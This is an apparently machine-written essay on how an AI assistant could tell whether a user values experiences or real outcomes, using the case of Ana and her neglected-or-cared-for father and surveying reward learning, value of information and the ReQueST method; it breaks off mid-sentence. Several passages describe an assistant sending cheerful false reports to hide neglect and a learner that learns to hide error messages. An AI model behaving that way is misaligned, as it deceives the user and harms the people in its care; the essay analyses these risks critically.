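# Questions and experiments to tell whether a person values experiences or outcomes

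## The two hypotheses and why watching people does not decide between them

A person can want something to be true, and she can also want the experience of its being true. Usually the same event satisfies both wants. Someone who hopes her sister has recovered also hopes to hear that she has, and a phone call with the good news gives her both. But if the news is wrong or never comes, one want can be satisfied without the other, and it matters which she had. Philosophers have long discussed this distinction in debates about what makes a life go well. It now matters in practice too, because researchers are building AI assistants that infer what people want from what they do. Even a great deal of information about a user may not reveal whether she wants a thing or the impression of it. An assistant could ask her about imagined cases, offer her real choices whose results she will never learn,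 or set up situations in which her experience differs from the facts. Each method has drawbacks, which may be unreliable answers, deception or harm.

Suppose Ana's father lives alone in a distant town, and she pays an AI assistant to look after him. It hires the carers, orders his food and medicine, and writes to her every week about how he is. She cannot visit, so the weekly reports are her only information about him. The reports are good and Ana is pleased, but we cannot tell from this whether she is paying for her father to be well or for the experience of believing that he is.

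The possible answers are claims about Ana's reward function, the rule that gives how good each situation is for her by her own standards. The assistant has to estimate this rule. Here, w is the state of the world, in this case her father's actual condition, and e is Ana's experience, including her beliefs.

- On the **experience hypothesis** her reward is R(e). It depends only on her own experiences and beliefs, so a convincing false report is worth as much to her as a true one.
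- On the **outcome hypothesis** her reward is R(w). It depends on how her father is, whether or not she ever finds out.
- On the **mixed hypothesis** her reward is a·R(e) + (1−a)·R(w), where the weight a lies between 0 and 1, and the question becomes how large a is.

(R(e) and R(w) are two different functions, and a means something only once both have a common scale. Below, each runs from 0 to 1.)

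The alignment researcher John Wentworth states the outcome hypothesis about himself in *The Pointers Problem*. He writes that if an AI tricks him into thinking things are great, that does not make them great. He may also prefer that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if he never finds out. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* discusses a view from the psychology of reward that is close to the experience hypothesis. On this view, the part of us that learns from reward sits inside the mind and receives signals from the rest of the organism. If that is right, brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. Butlin counts this as a reason against aiming AI systems at human reward functions understood this way.

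With 1 for good and 0 for bad, Ana's possible weeks look like this:

| Father | Report | Experience hypothesis | Outcome hypothesis | Mixed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| well | good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| neglected | bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neglected | good | 1 | 0 | a |
| well | bad | 0 | 1 | 1−a |

The hypotheses disagree only in the last two rows, and an honest, competent assistant never produces either of them.

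### Learning a reward function from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner instead watches someone act, assumes that she acts well or nearly well by her own standard, and searches for reward functions that would explain her actions. Many functions usually fit her behaviour, as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out, and some earlier methods used a rule of thumb to pick one.

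Their own proposal is a version of what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and pursue the same reward function, which contains a parameter θ that only the person knows. In Ana's case, θ could be as simple as the weight a. Because the assistant's payoff is the person's actual reward, it gains by learning what she wants, and she gains by teaching it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took the idea beyond toy problems in *AssistanceZero*, training an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10^400 possible houses they had in mind. In a test with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed.

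In that Minecraft game, a block that brings the structure closer to the goal earns +1 and a block that takes it further away earns −1. The reward leaves out the player's satisfaction with the house. The omission is harmless there, but a similar one can exclude the experience hypothesis before any data are collected, because a reward function can depend only on what the model describes. If the states record the father's health but not what Ana experiences and believes, then no value of θ yields R(e), and the assistant cannot infer it from anything she does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about time, that a reward function cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise unless each state includes the relevant history.

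In the original game, both players see the full state of the world at every step, so a false report cannot arise. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the more realistic case in which each player sees only part of the state. The person's beliefs about the world can then be incomplete or wrong, yet her reward still depends only on states and actions, not separately on what she observes. Ana's mind is part of the world, so a designer can include her beliefs in the state, but the designer has to think of doing this.

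### Why ordinary data do not decide

Suppose the assistant starts out giving the experience and outcome hypotheses equal probability, then watches Ana choose between two care agencies. One keeps its clients well in nine weeks out of ten, the other in five, and both report truthfully. On the outcome hypothesis, the first agency is better for Ana by 0.4 a week because her father is well more often. On the experience hypothesis, it is better by the same amount because good reports come more often. Researchers commonly assume that the probability of someone choosing the better option depends on how much better it is, so both hypotheses predict the same probability that Ana picks the first agency. After seeing her choice, or a thousand more like it, the assistant would still give the two hypotheses equal probability. Her moods don't distinguish them either, since good news pleases her and bad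 news upsets her on both hypotheses.

Watching Ana does not decide between the hypotheses even when a report is wrong and e and w differ. If she believes the report, she acts on it whichever hypothesis is true. She renews the contract whether she wants her father to be well and thinks he is, or wants peace of mind and has it. *The Pointers Problem* contains the general argument that even a flawless reasoner can act only on her estimate of how things are, so her behaviour cannot reveal how she values the gap between the estimate and the truth. It also cannot reveal how much she values things that her choices do not affect. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, likewise holds that people care about much more than their actions can show. He proposes that an AI should infer some of a person's values from her other values, which might help with Ana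 if her attitude to the truth is consistent across her life.

Even checking does not show which hypothesis is right. Ana might telephone a neighbour to ask whether the reports are accurate because she cares about the facts, or because doubt is unpleasant and she wants peace of mind. The assistant needs a separating case, a real or imagined situation in which the two hypotheses predict different choices. For that, Ana generally has to know, when she chooses, that her experience may not match her father's condition. Such cases are rare in daily life with a reliable assistant, though a learner that can choose the circumstances in which it observes her may do better than one that cannot.

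Standard training methods can produce systems that act as if people value experiences, even when they value outcomes. Many current systems learn from human feedback. People compare pieces of a system's work, and developers train it towards the ones they preferred. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only part of what the system did. In its model, the person's reward depends on the true state of the world, so she fits the outcome hypothesis, but she has to judge by what she observes. A learner that assumes she saw everything ends up optimising how good things look to her. In the paper's simplest example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the user takes the absence of error messages as a sign of success, the assistant learns to hide them.

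The same arithmetic applies to Ana. Suppose she takes a good report to mean a 95 per cent chance that her father is well. She will then value every week with a good report at 0.95, and the learner will assign 0.95 to a week of neglect with a good report, whose true worth on the outcome hypothesis is 0. The error would vanish if she knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. They also set aside the harder case, which Ana faces every week, in which the AI itself tells people how things turned out. For example, a system that manages someone's savings might falsely assure them that the savings are growing.

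So such a learner can treat an Ana who cares about outcomes almost as if she cared about appearances, while a model that leaves out her beliefs makes the opposite mistake. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that reward learning mixes preferences with beliefs, biases and passing states such as hunger. They prefer to describe the result as a picture of the person's current cognitive state rather than of her preferences.

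### Means and ends

Even if the assistant notices that Ana welcomes both her father's health and the good report, it may not know which she wants for the sake of the other. She might want him to be well as a means to her own peace of mind, or she might welcome the report only as a sign that he is well.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the general form of this confusion with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an assistant watches. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste and is thinking of her health, the assistant would do better to look for a healthier ice cream. Vegetables are a terminal goal (wanted for themselves) in the first case and an instrumental goal in the second. Common reward learning methods do not distinguish the two, because people choose partly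 based on what they expect to follow, and the methods treat that expectation as reward.

To measure the error, the paper uses r for the person's true reward and V for the value of a state, which is roughly the reward that will follow from it compared with the average. A learned reward function conflates the two when, apart from shifts and changes of scale, it equals (1−β)·r + β·V, with β above 0 and at most 1. Here β measures a mistake in the learner, unlike the a in the mixed hypothesis, which describes Ana herself. The paper proves that the mistake can be total: if people consider what comes after when they compare single steps, and the learner assumes that they are judging only immediate reward, then with unlimited data the learned function matches V up to a constant.

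A learned reward function can do great damage if it even slightly conflates a step toward a goal with the goal itself. In one model, an agent must pass through an unpleasant middle state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward M, and it then needs a long time to return to the goal. Suppose the round trip takes about a hundred steps and the learned function wrongly gives the middle state a reward of M/20. Staying in the middle state then appears to yield M/20 per step, while going for the goal appears to yield only about M/100. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible average. This happens with any fixed minimum of conflation, however small, once M is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit. Something similar has happened in practice, when an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* with rewards learned from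 people stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level.

A good report resembles that middle state in that the assistant can produce one every week with almost no effort. The parallel is loose, because the theorems concern steps towards a later reward, and a report is evidence of the father's health more than a step towards it. Still, the theorems give reason to worry about an assistant that has mistakenly put even a little weight on the report.

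An earlier paper, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), offers a partial remedy. It models a person as judging a stretch of events by the reward it contains plus her own, possibly wrong, estimate of what will follow. A chess player may favour sequences in which her opponent loses the queen, but only because she thinks they lead to a win. A learner using this model can infer that she cares only about winning, even when her beliefs about the game are false. However, the proof assumes that the learner is given her preferences between all finite stretches of events. In Ana's case, these include her preference between a neglected father with cheerful reports and a healthy father with grim ones, which watching her never reveals.

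### What hangs on the answer

Suppose neglecting the father would save Ana money, and the saving is worth s to her on the table's scale under either hypothesis. Honest care gives her 1, and neglect with a cheerful false report gives her a + s. By her own values, the deception is better for her whenever s is greater than 1−a. If a is 1, any saving is enough. If a is 0.3, the saving has to be worth more than 0.7. If a is 0, it has to be worth more to her than her father's welfare, and then she would have agreed to the neglect openly.

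Ana's reward function permits the assistant to manage appearances if the experience hypothesis is true, but doing so betrays her if the outcome hypothesis is true. (Her father also has interests, which her reward function does not settle.) Laidlaw and colleagues say assistance games have the advantage of removing the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the true reward and not on the user's ratings. That is right if the true reward is R(w), but if it is R(e), an assistant that plays the game perfectly will send cheerful reports whatever happens.

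One of the two possible mistakes is also harder to discover than the other. If the assistant wrongly assumes that Ana cares about outcomes, it will send her some bad news she would rather not have heard, and she can complain. If it wrongly assumes that she cares only about her experience, her father will go without care while she receives cheerful reports, and as long as she believes them, the assistant can't learn from her behaviour that it was wrong.

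## What makes a query informative, and when the answer is worth having

Suppose Ana has a little money to spare each month, and the assistant offers to spend it either on warmer writing and more photographs in her weekly reports or on an extra nurse's visit that no report will mention. The experience hypothesis predicts that she will choose the improved reports, and the outcome hypothesis predicts that she will choose the visit. Because these predictions differ, the offer is a separating case.

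People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the predictions are probabilities. Suppose Ana would pick the brighter reports with probability 0.9 if the experience hypothesis is true and 0.2 if the outcome hypothesis is true. (These figures, like the others about Ana, are illustrative.) Neither probability is 0 or 1, because if she cares only about experience, she might enjoy the thought of having paid for a nurse, and if she cares only about her father, she might doubt that one more visit would help him.

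Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Even odds between two hypotheses are one bit of uncertainty, and certainty is zero. If p is the probability of the experience hypothesis, the uncertainty is H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p). A query's expected information gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer, as defined in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023). According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, the statistician Lindley showed in 1956 how to compare experiments this way when the only purpose is to learn. Here is the calculation for the offer to Ana, starting from even odds.

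| Ana picks | Chance of this answer | Experience hypothesis afterwards | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| brighter reports | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 bits |
| the nurse | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.50 bits |

On average, 0.60 bits of uncertainty would remain after the answer, so the expected gain is about 0.40 bits. Picking the nurse would be the stronger evidence because it favours the outcome hypothesis by 8 to 1, while picking the reports favours the experience hypothesis by only 4.5 to 1.

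We learn nothing from watching Ana pay for care that the assistant reports accurately, because both hypotheses give her the same probability of paying. The information comes entirely from the gap between the two predicted probabilities, so narrowing the gap reduces it. If embarrassment made Ana choose the nurse seven times in ten even under the experience hypothesis, the same offer would yield only 0.01 bits.

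### What a choice can reveal

Ana can respond only to what she believes about her father and what she expects each option to do. Lang and colleagues include this limit in their model of human feedback. They prove that if a learner knew a person's beliefs exactly and allowed for them, the person's comparisons would still determine the reward of each course of events only up to a constant and an "ambiguity", meaning changes to the reward that don't affect the comparisons. In some settings there is no ambiguity, but in others it allows arbitrarily bad decisions.

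Ana's choices may not reveal whether she values her father's being well or only the reports about him. Suppose, as before, that she takes a good report to mean a 95 per cent chance that he is well, and a bad one to mean a 10 per cent chance. On the outcome hypothesis, she expects a value of 0.95 from a week with a good report and 0.10 from a week with a bad one. Now suppose a second Ana cares only about the reports, and values a good one at 0.95 and a bad one at 0.10. The two will make the same choices between agencies, prices or contracts, as long as they think a good report means the same thing whichever option they take.

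For any reward function of the form R(w), averaging R(w) over what Ana would believe about the world after each experience gives a function of experience alone that predicts the same choices. This fails only if Ana thinks the options differ in how experience relates to fact. The offer of the nurse meets this condition, because one option improves the reports but not her father's condition, the other does the reverse, and Ana knows this when she chooses.

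Every design has to meet this condition, which rules out an experiment in which the assistant secretly lets the father's care slip, keeps sending Ana cheerful reports, and watches what she does. As long as she believes the reports, she renews the contract under both hypotheses, so the father would suffer and the assistant would gain no information about which is true.

To get evidence from such a divergence, the assistant has to bring it into what Ana knows when she chooses:

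- It can tell her beforehand that her experience and the facts will differ, and let her choose.
- It can tell her afterwards and then give her a further choice.
- It can describe the divergence without bringing it about, and ask what she would choose.

If a person learns the truth only after she has chosen, it takes a further choice to tell whether she values experiences or outcomes, and the two hypotheses must predict different decisions in that choice. Her earlier choices still aren't evidence, because she made them without knowing the truth. Her reaction to the news is weak evidence, because bad news would upset her under either hypothesis.

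Telling Ana beforehand can also make her answer less informative. A cheerful report gives little comfort to someone who knows it is false, so if the assistant offered her comforting lies, she might refuse under both hypotheses. Warmer writing and extra photographs avoid this problem because she can enjoy them while knowing exactly what they are.

### Choosing the environment

A learner that can change a person's circumstances may find out more than one that only watches. Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how much more in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, beginning with two different reasons why a learner may fail to identify a reward function.

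One reason behaviour may not identify a reward function is representational. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes nobody's behaviour in any environment, just as it makes no difference whether prices are in dollars or cents. No experiment can reveal such a difference, and Amin and Singh argue that none needs to. The other reason is experimental. Two reward functions may fit the behaviour observed so far but lead to different behaviour in other situations. They give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x, passing through a square y on the way. The agent may like y, or y may simply be on the route. Its path after the walls are moved can show which is true.

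Their main theorem concerns an "omnipotent experimenter" who can make any action lead to any state with any probability. This experimenter can find the reward of all d states, each to within ε on a scale from 0 to 1, using on the order of log(d/ε) environments. First the experimenter compares states in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and the worst. Then the experimenter has the agent choose between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, halving the range of possible odds after each choice until the agent is nearly indifferent. For the four kinds of week that Ana can have (father well or neglected, report good or bad), this takes eleven environments, with two to find the best, two more to find the worst, and seven to place the rest to within 0.01.

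Amin and Singh concede that nobody has such powers, so they also study an experimenter who can choose only from a limited set of environments. A simple rule for this case is to always pick the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions. It needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested the rule on a ten-by-ten grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

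*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) keeps the person's own reward fixed and adds a known task reward, such as a payment, that the learner can vary. If the learner can choose both the environment and the payment, it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to learn the person's reward to within ε, however many states there are, because each demonstration tests all the states at once. If it can vary only the payment, it may fail completely. When some combination of features is the same for every available option, the learner may never recover the part of the person's reward that depends on that combination.

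That is Ana's situation with an honest assistant. Every option has two features, the quality of the reports and her father's condition. Accurate reporting keeps the two equal, so their difference is zero for every option. The assistant is trying to learn how her reward divides between them. By varying the price, it could learn how much a good week is worth to her, but never how much of that worth comes from the report.

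Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a less perfect chooser, who takes every action sometimes and better ones more often. In a single environment, even complete knowledge of her behaviour leaves one free number per state. With four kinds of week and two actions in each, there are eight unknown rewards, but her behaviour supplies only four independent facts about them. The four undetermined numbers are how much she values being in each state for the sake of what comes later, and they can be anything. Two environments are usually enough to recover the reward up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. (Different degrees of patience can also be enough, but the assistant can hardly change how patient Ana is.) Here the scale of the rewards can be recovered too, because the theorem assumes we know how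 strongly the chooser's behaviour responds to differences in value.

All three results assume that the person's reward stays the same across environments, and that both she and the learner know how the environment works. Amin and Singh also assume that she acts optimally and that her reward depends only on the state. We can satisfy that last condition under every hypothesis about Ana by including her beliefs in the state, so that "neglected, and she thinks he is well" counts as a state, but other assumptions then fail.

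The theorems let a person's action depend on the whole state, but Ana's can't, because a false belief hides part of it from her. Suppose the assistant puts her in the state where her father is neglected and she gets a good report, then lets her stay or move to one where he is well and she hears nothing. Under the outcome hypothesis, she should move. But she stays, because she thinks he is already well. The tournament would count this as proof that a neglected father and a good report are at least as good for her as a healthy father and no report. The result would wrongly support the experience hypothesis when she cares only about her father.

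Cao and colleagues also observe that nobody can identify the reward of a state that never occurs, and two of Ana's four states never occur if the assistant is honest. To produce them, an experimenter would have to neglect an old man or deceive his daughter into thinking he was being neglected, and manipulating people to learn about them needs its own justification.

So a narrower form of the theorems holds for Ana. It applies if she has true beliefs when she chooses and understands what each option will do to her father and to her own later beliefs. Being mistaken or ignorant later is then among the consequences she is choosing between. A few well-chosen offers could then show whether she values experiences or outcomes, which years of observation could not.

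A remark in the 2017 paper shows how easy the difficulty is to overlook. When the learner does not choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues let the person step in whenever the learner's behaviour falls short, and they bound the number of mistakes the learner will make. They add that poor behaviour the person fails to notice arguably should not count as a mistake. This is reasonable if Ana values experiences, but if she values outcomes, the unnoticed failures are the ones she would mind most.

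### Estimating the weight

Ana may well care about both experiences and outcomes. If so, the assistant has to find a, the weight she gives to experience. A single choice can only show whether a is above or below some threshold.

Suppose one option improves Ana's experience by x and the other improves her father's condition by y. She prefers the first if a·x is greater than (1−a)·y, or equivalently if a is greater than y/(x+y). If her a is 0.3, she chooses reports that are better by 0.5 over care that is better by 0.1, because the threshold is 0.17. But she chooses care that is better by 0.5 over reports that are better by 0.1, because the threshold is then 0.83. A yes-or-no test would classify her under the experience hypothesis in the first case and the outcome hypothesis in the second. The assistant can instead estimate the rate at which she trades one for the other by varying x and y until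 she is indifferent.

Amin and Singh's gambles do this well. If the best week (father well, good report) counts as 1 and the worst (neglected, bad report) as 0, then a week of neglect with a good report is worth a. The assistant can describe that week to Ana and ask whether she would rather have it for certain or take a gamble with probability p of the best week and 1−p of the worst. The p at which she can't decide is her a. If she makes no mistakes, seven answers are enough to place it within 0.01. But people do make mistakes, and in a plain halving search one mistake sends every later question into the wrong half. An assistant would do better to keep a probability for every possible a and update them all after each answer, allowing for some chance of a mistake. This handles random mistakes, but if her answers lean consistently one way and the assistant does not allow for it, the estimate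 will settle on the wrong value.

The fourth kind of week, in which the father is well but the report is bad, provides a check on the mixed hypothesis. It should be worth 1−a, so the two indifference points should add up to 1. If they were 0.2 and 0.6, the mixed hypothesis as stated would be wrong. One explanation would be that Ana dislikes being mistaken in either direction, which none of the three hypotheses allows for.

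### What the answer is worth

An assistant asks questions so that it can act better afterwards. Suppose it must soon decide how to spend Ana's money for the coming year. It can buy better care for her father and report on it truthfully, which is worth 8 to her on either hypothesis because she gets both the better care and the news of it. Or it can buy brighter reports, which are worth 10 to her on the experience hypothesis and 0 on the outcome hypothesis. In a variant of the second plan, the assistant pays for the reports by cutting the care her father already has.

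| Plan | Experience hypothesis | Outcome hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| better care, truthfully reported | 8 | 8 |
| brighter reports | 10 | 0 |
| brighter reports, existing care cut | 10 | −20 |

The value of information is how much the assistant expects an answer to improve its decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), and turns it into a rule for AI assistants. For each possible answer to a question, the assistant works out the best action and its expected value. It averages these values over the answers, then subtracts the expected value of the best action available without asking and a penalty for asking. If no question scores above zero, the assistant acts without asking.

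Of the first two plans, care is worth 8 and brighter reports are worth 5 on average, so an assistant that doesn't ask Ana anything buys care. The assistant could instead first ask her to choose between the reports and the nurse. If she picks the nurse, it still buys care. If she picks the reports, the probability of the experience hypothesis is 0.82 and brighter reports are worth 8.18, so it switches to them. Averaged over both answers, the chosen plan is worth 8.1, so the question yields 0.40 bits but adds only 0.1 in value.

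If the third plan replaces the second, the same question is worth nothing. Brighter reports are now better than care only if the probability of the experience hypothesis exceeds 0.93, and Ana's answer can't raise it above 0.82. The assistant would still learn 0.40 bits, but it would buy care whatever she said. An infallible answer would be worth 1 with either plan, because half the time it would reveal that the experience hypothesis was true, and the assistant would gain 2 by switching to brighter reports.

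Two fallible answers can be worth having even when one alone is not. If Ana picked the experience-favouring option in two tests with independent errors, the probability would rise to 0.95 and the assistant would switch even with −20 at stake. Planning for both tests is worth 0.25. An assistant that plans only one question ahead would never ask the first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method.

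The more informative of two questions can be the less valuable one. Suppose, for the first two plans, that the assistant knows only that a lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Brighter reports are worth 10a, so they are better than care only if a is above 0.8. Asking whether a is above 0.5 yields one bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can, but is worth nothing, because the assistant would choose care after either answer. Asking whether a is above 0.8 yields 0.72 bits and is worth 0.2, as much as knowing a exactly.

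Expected information gain equals the value of information when a forecaster's only task is to state probabilities and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) contains the standard derivation. A psychologist studying Ana might be such a forecaster, but Ana's assistant also has to decide how to spend a budget.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured the practical difference. Their system guesses what an ambiguous request may mean, simulates the user's answers to several candidate questions, and asks one only if the answer should improve the result enough to justify the effort of answering. They compared it with versions that ask questions just to reduce uncertainty. In one set of trials, those versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions and gave answers of about the same quality. Language models played the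 users, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real people would respond, but it shows that an assistant can keep reducing its uncertainty after this has stopped improving its answers.

Stakes matter as much as uncertainty. Dong and colleagues mixed a game of guessing animals, worth 1 for a correct guess, with diagnosing diseases from medical conversations, worth 10. With a small penalty per question, their rule scored 14.14. The best alternative, which asked questions until its confidence passed a tuned threshold, scored 11.49. In Ana's case, asking may mean a few uncomfortable minutes once, while the answer can help with every decision that depends on it.

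Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of the claim that asking a question can do no harm if it uses no resources, since the assistant is free to ignore the answer. Their proof assumes that the question changes only what the assistant knows and not the value of any action. Questions about experience and outcome can violate that condition. Being asked about care that no report will mention may make Ana wonder what else the reports leave out. If the experience hypothesis is true, her unease is itself a loss. If that loss is 0.3 and the hypothesis has even odds of being true, the expected loss is 0.15, more than the 0.1 the answer was worth.

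These calculations average over the two hypotheses, so they also need a common unit for what Ana gains if one is true and what she gains if the other is. Choice data may not supply that unit. By Amin and Singh's argument, multiplying the experience column by five would not change any of the choices that the experience hypothesis predicts. But brighter reports would then be worth 25 on average, against 24 for care, and the assistant would buy them without asking. Differences of scale don't affect predictions of what a person will do, but they matter when an assistant has to act without knowing which hypothesis is true. Measuring everything by what Ana would pay is one way to fix a unit, but it is a convention, and nothing in her choices requires it.

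Of the first two plans, honest care is only 2 short of the best option on the experience hypothesis and is the best on the outcome hypothesis, so even an infallible answer is worth no more than 1. A better compromise would lower this value. Suppose the assistant spends most of the money on care and a little on writing its truthful reports well, and that this is worth 9.5 on the experience hypothesis and 7.8 on the outcome hypothesis. An infallible answer is then worth 0.35, and Ana's actual answer 0.005. If some plan were at least as good as every other on both hypotheses, no answer could lead to a better choice, and the assistant would not need to ask.

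Such a plan also lets Ana correct the assistant afterwards instead of answering a question first, if she can see what it is doing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their system asked fewer questions when users could correct it afterwards, because a correction could take the place of an answer. But Ana can't correct neglect that she doesn't know about, so corrections can replace a question only if the assistant starts from the honest plan.

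## Asking hypothetical questions

It harms nobody to describe to Ana a week in which her father is neglected while she receives cheerful reports. The description also tells her both how her father would be and what she would believe, whereas in a real week like that she would know only what she believed. Each hypothesis implies how much she values such a week, whether or not it happens, so her opinion of it is evidence about which hypothesis is true, provided she can judge a situation she has only imagined.

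Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have used imagined situations because real ones can be dangerous. For example, a car that learns only from its own mistakes has to drive off the road to learn that it shouldn't. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed simulating the accident and asking a person to judge it, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*.

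### How ReQueST picks its questions

Their method is called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It is for people who can recognise good and dangerous behaviour when they see it but can't write down a reward function in advance. It has four steps:

1. The system records what happens when an agent acts at random, and from these records it trains a model of the environment. The model can generate imagined trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) and estimate how likely each one is.
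2. The system composes new trajectories to show the person, using four criteria.
3. The person labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system retrains its reward model on all the labels so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. Only then does an agent use it in the real environment.

The first criterion in step 2 favours trajectories whose reward is uncertain. The system keeps several versions of the reward model and looks for trajectories on which their predictions differ. The second criterion favours trajectories that the current reward model rates highest, because the person may see that they are bad. The third favours those the model rates lowest, so that the labels include enough dangerous situations. The fourth favours trajectories unlike any the person has already labelled.

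The second criterion would be especially useful to Ana. If the assistant has wrongly learned to value a week of neglect with a cheerful report almost as highly as a good week, and neglect also saves money, the assistant may rank the week of neglect highest. ReQueST would then describe that week to Ana as a candidate for her ideal week, and she could reject it before anyone had neglected her father.

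Informative trajectories can be bizarre, so the system also considers how realistic they are. It picks the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ),

where J(τ) is the score on one of the four criteria and p(τ) is the trajectory's probability according to the model of the environment. The number λ sets the price of being unrealistic. If λ is 0, the system may show people scenes that they can't interpret and that will never occur. If λ is very large, it shows them only ordinary events.

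The best λ varied between the paper's three tasks. An intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits. In a driving game, where strange images were hard to interpret, the system did best when it kept to trajectories that were possible according to the model. In a navigation task, which Reddy and colleagues had designed to require this, it had to ignore realism altogether.

### What the experiments found

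In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It practised from a corner far from the trap, then started its test in the opposite corner, with the trap in the way. Two comparison methods were limited to questions about places the agent had visited in practice. They learned to recognise none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

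These "users" were programs that labelled each situation according to a known reward function, so the experiment could not show whether people would give useful answers. The set-up also made the comparison methods unlikely to come across the trap. When the test started in the same place as practice, ReQueST did no better than those methods, and sometimes worse. Imagined cases are therefore most useful when later decisions may involve situations that the data don't cover, such as a false report from an assistant that has always been honest.

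Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena, where they had to collect apples without falling off the edge. They spent another 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. The trained agent collected two of the three apples on average. A conventional agent learned to collect all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning. Overall, ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of between 3 and 20, and the remaining ones were contractors' mistakes while exploring.

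With simple labels in place of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the labels contained very little information about the task. The contractors were also following instructions to draw the curve higher as the agent approached an apple. The study shows that people can evaluate imagined footage by a standard they have been given, which is easier than working out what they want.

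### From the trolley to Ana

Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to explain the purpose of rare cases. A train is heading towards some people, and the driver can divert it onto another track. A consequentialist wants as few people as possible to be harmed, while the deontologist in this example refuses to divert the train towards anyone. Both make the same choice if one track is empty or if the current track has fewer people than the other, so no number of such cases can show which of them is driving. They disagree only when the current track has more people and the other is not empty. A system that looks for informative questions will ask about that case even if it has never occurred.

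For Ana, the rare cases are the weeks when the report does not match her father's condition. To ask about them with ReQueST, the assistant would need to model both the world (her father's health and what the letters say) and her experience (what she believes and feels after reading them).

The existing versions didn't need to separate these. In the apple task, for example, the reward model takes one simulated image at a time as input, so two situations that look the same get the same reward. If Ana's letters replaced the images, the learned reward could depend only on the letters, and the design would assume the experience hypothesis before she answered any questions.

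The realism term causes a further problem because an honest assistant's records contain no false reports. Suppose the model gives an ordinary week a probability of 0.5, and a question about it would yield no information. Suppose it gives a week of neglect with a cheerful letter a probability of 0.001, and a question about it would yield 0.5 bits. With natural logarithms, the first question scores −0.69λ and the second 0.5 − 6.91λ, so the system asks the second only if λ is below about 0.08. If the model gives such mismatched weeks a probability of zero, any λ above zero rules them out. A possible remedy is to assess the realism of the neglect and the letter separately, since both occur in real life and Ana can picture both.

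### Wording a separating question

Philosophers have had a separating question of their own since Robert Nozick described the experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked while you were in fact attached to a device. Would you plug in? In its short form the question leaves a great deal open:

- Are you alone in the machine, or are other conscious people in there with you?
- Are you wrong only about being in a machine, or also about what is going on in its simulated world?
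- Once inside, do you know where you are?
- What would your life outside be like, and does anyone there depend on you?
- Can you try the machine first, divide your time or change your mind, and will you remember having chosen?

People who fill these gaps differently may give different answers even if they value the same things. Someone might refuse only because her children need her. Someone else might accept, despite caring about reality, because she assumes life outside is dreadful.

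Here is a bad question for Ana:

> Would you rather hear comforting lies about your father or know the truth?

As with any offer of comforting lies, she may refuse whichever hypothesis is true, and the word "lies" sounds like an accusation. She may also assume that knowing the truth would let her help her father. Even a sincere preference for the truth would not support the outcome hypothesis, because R(w) is the same if her father's condition is the same either way. The question is about the accuracy of the reports, but it should make her choose between her father's condition and her own experience.

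A better version is longer:

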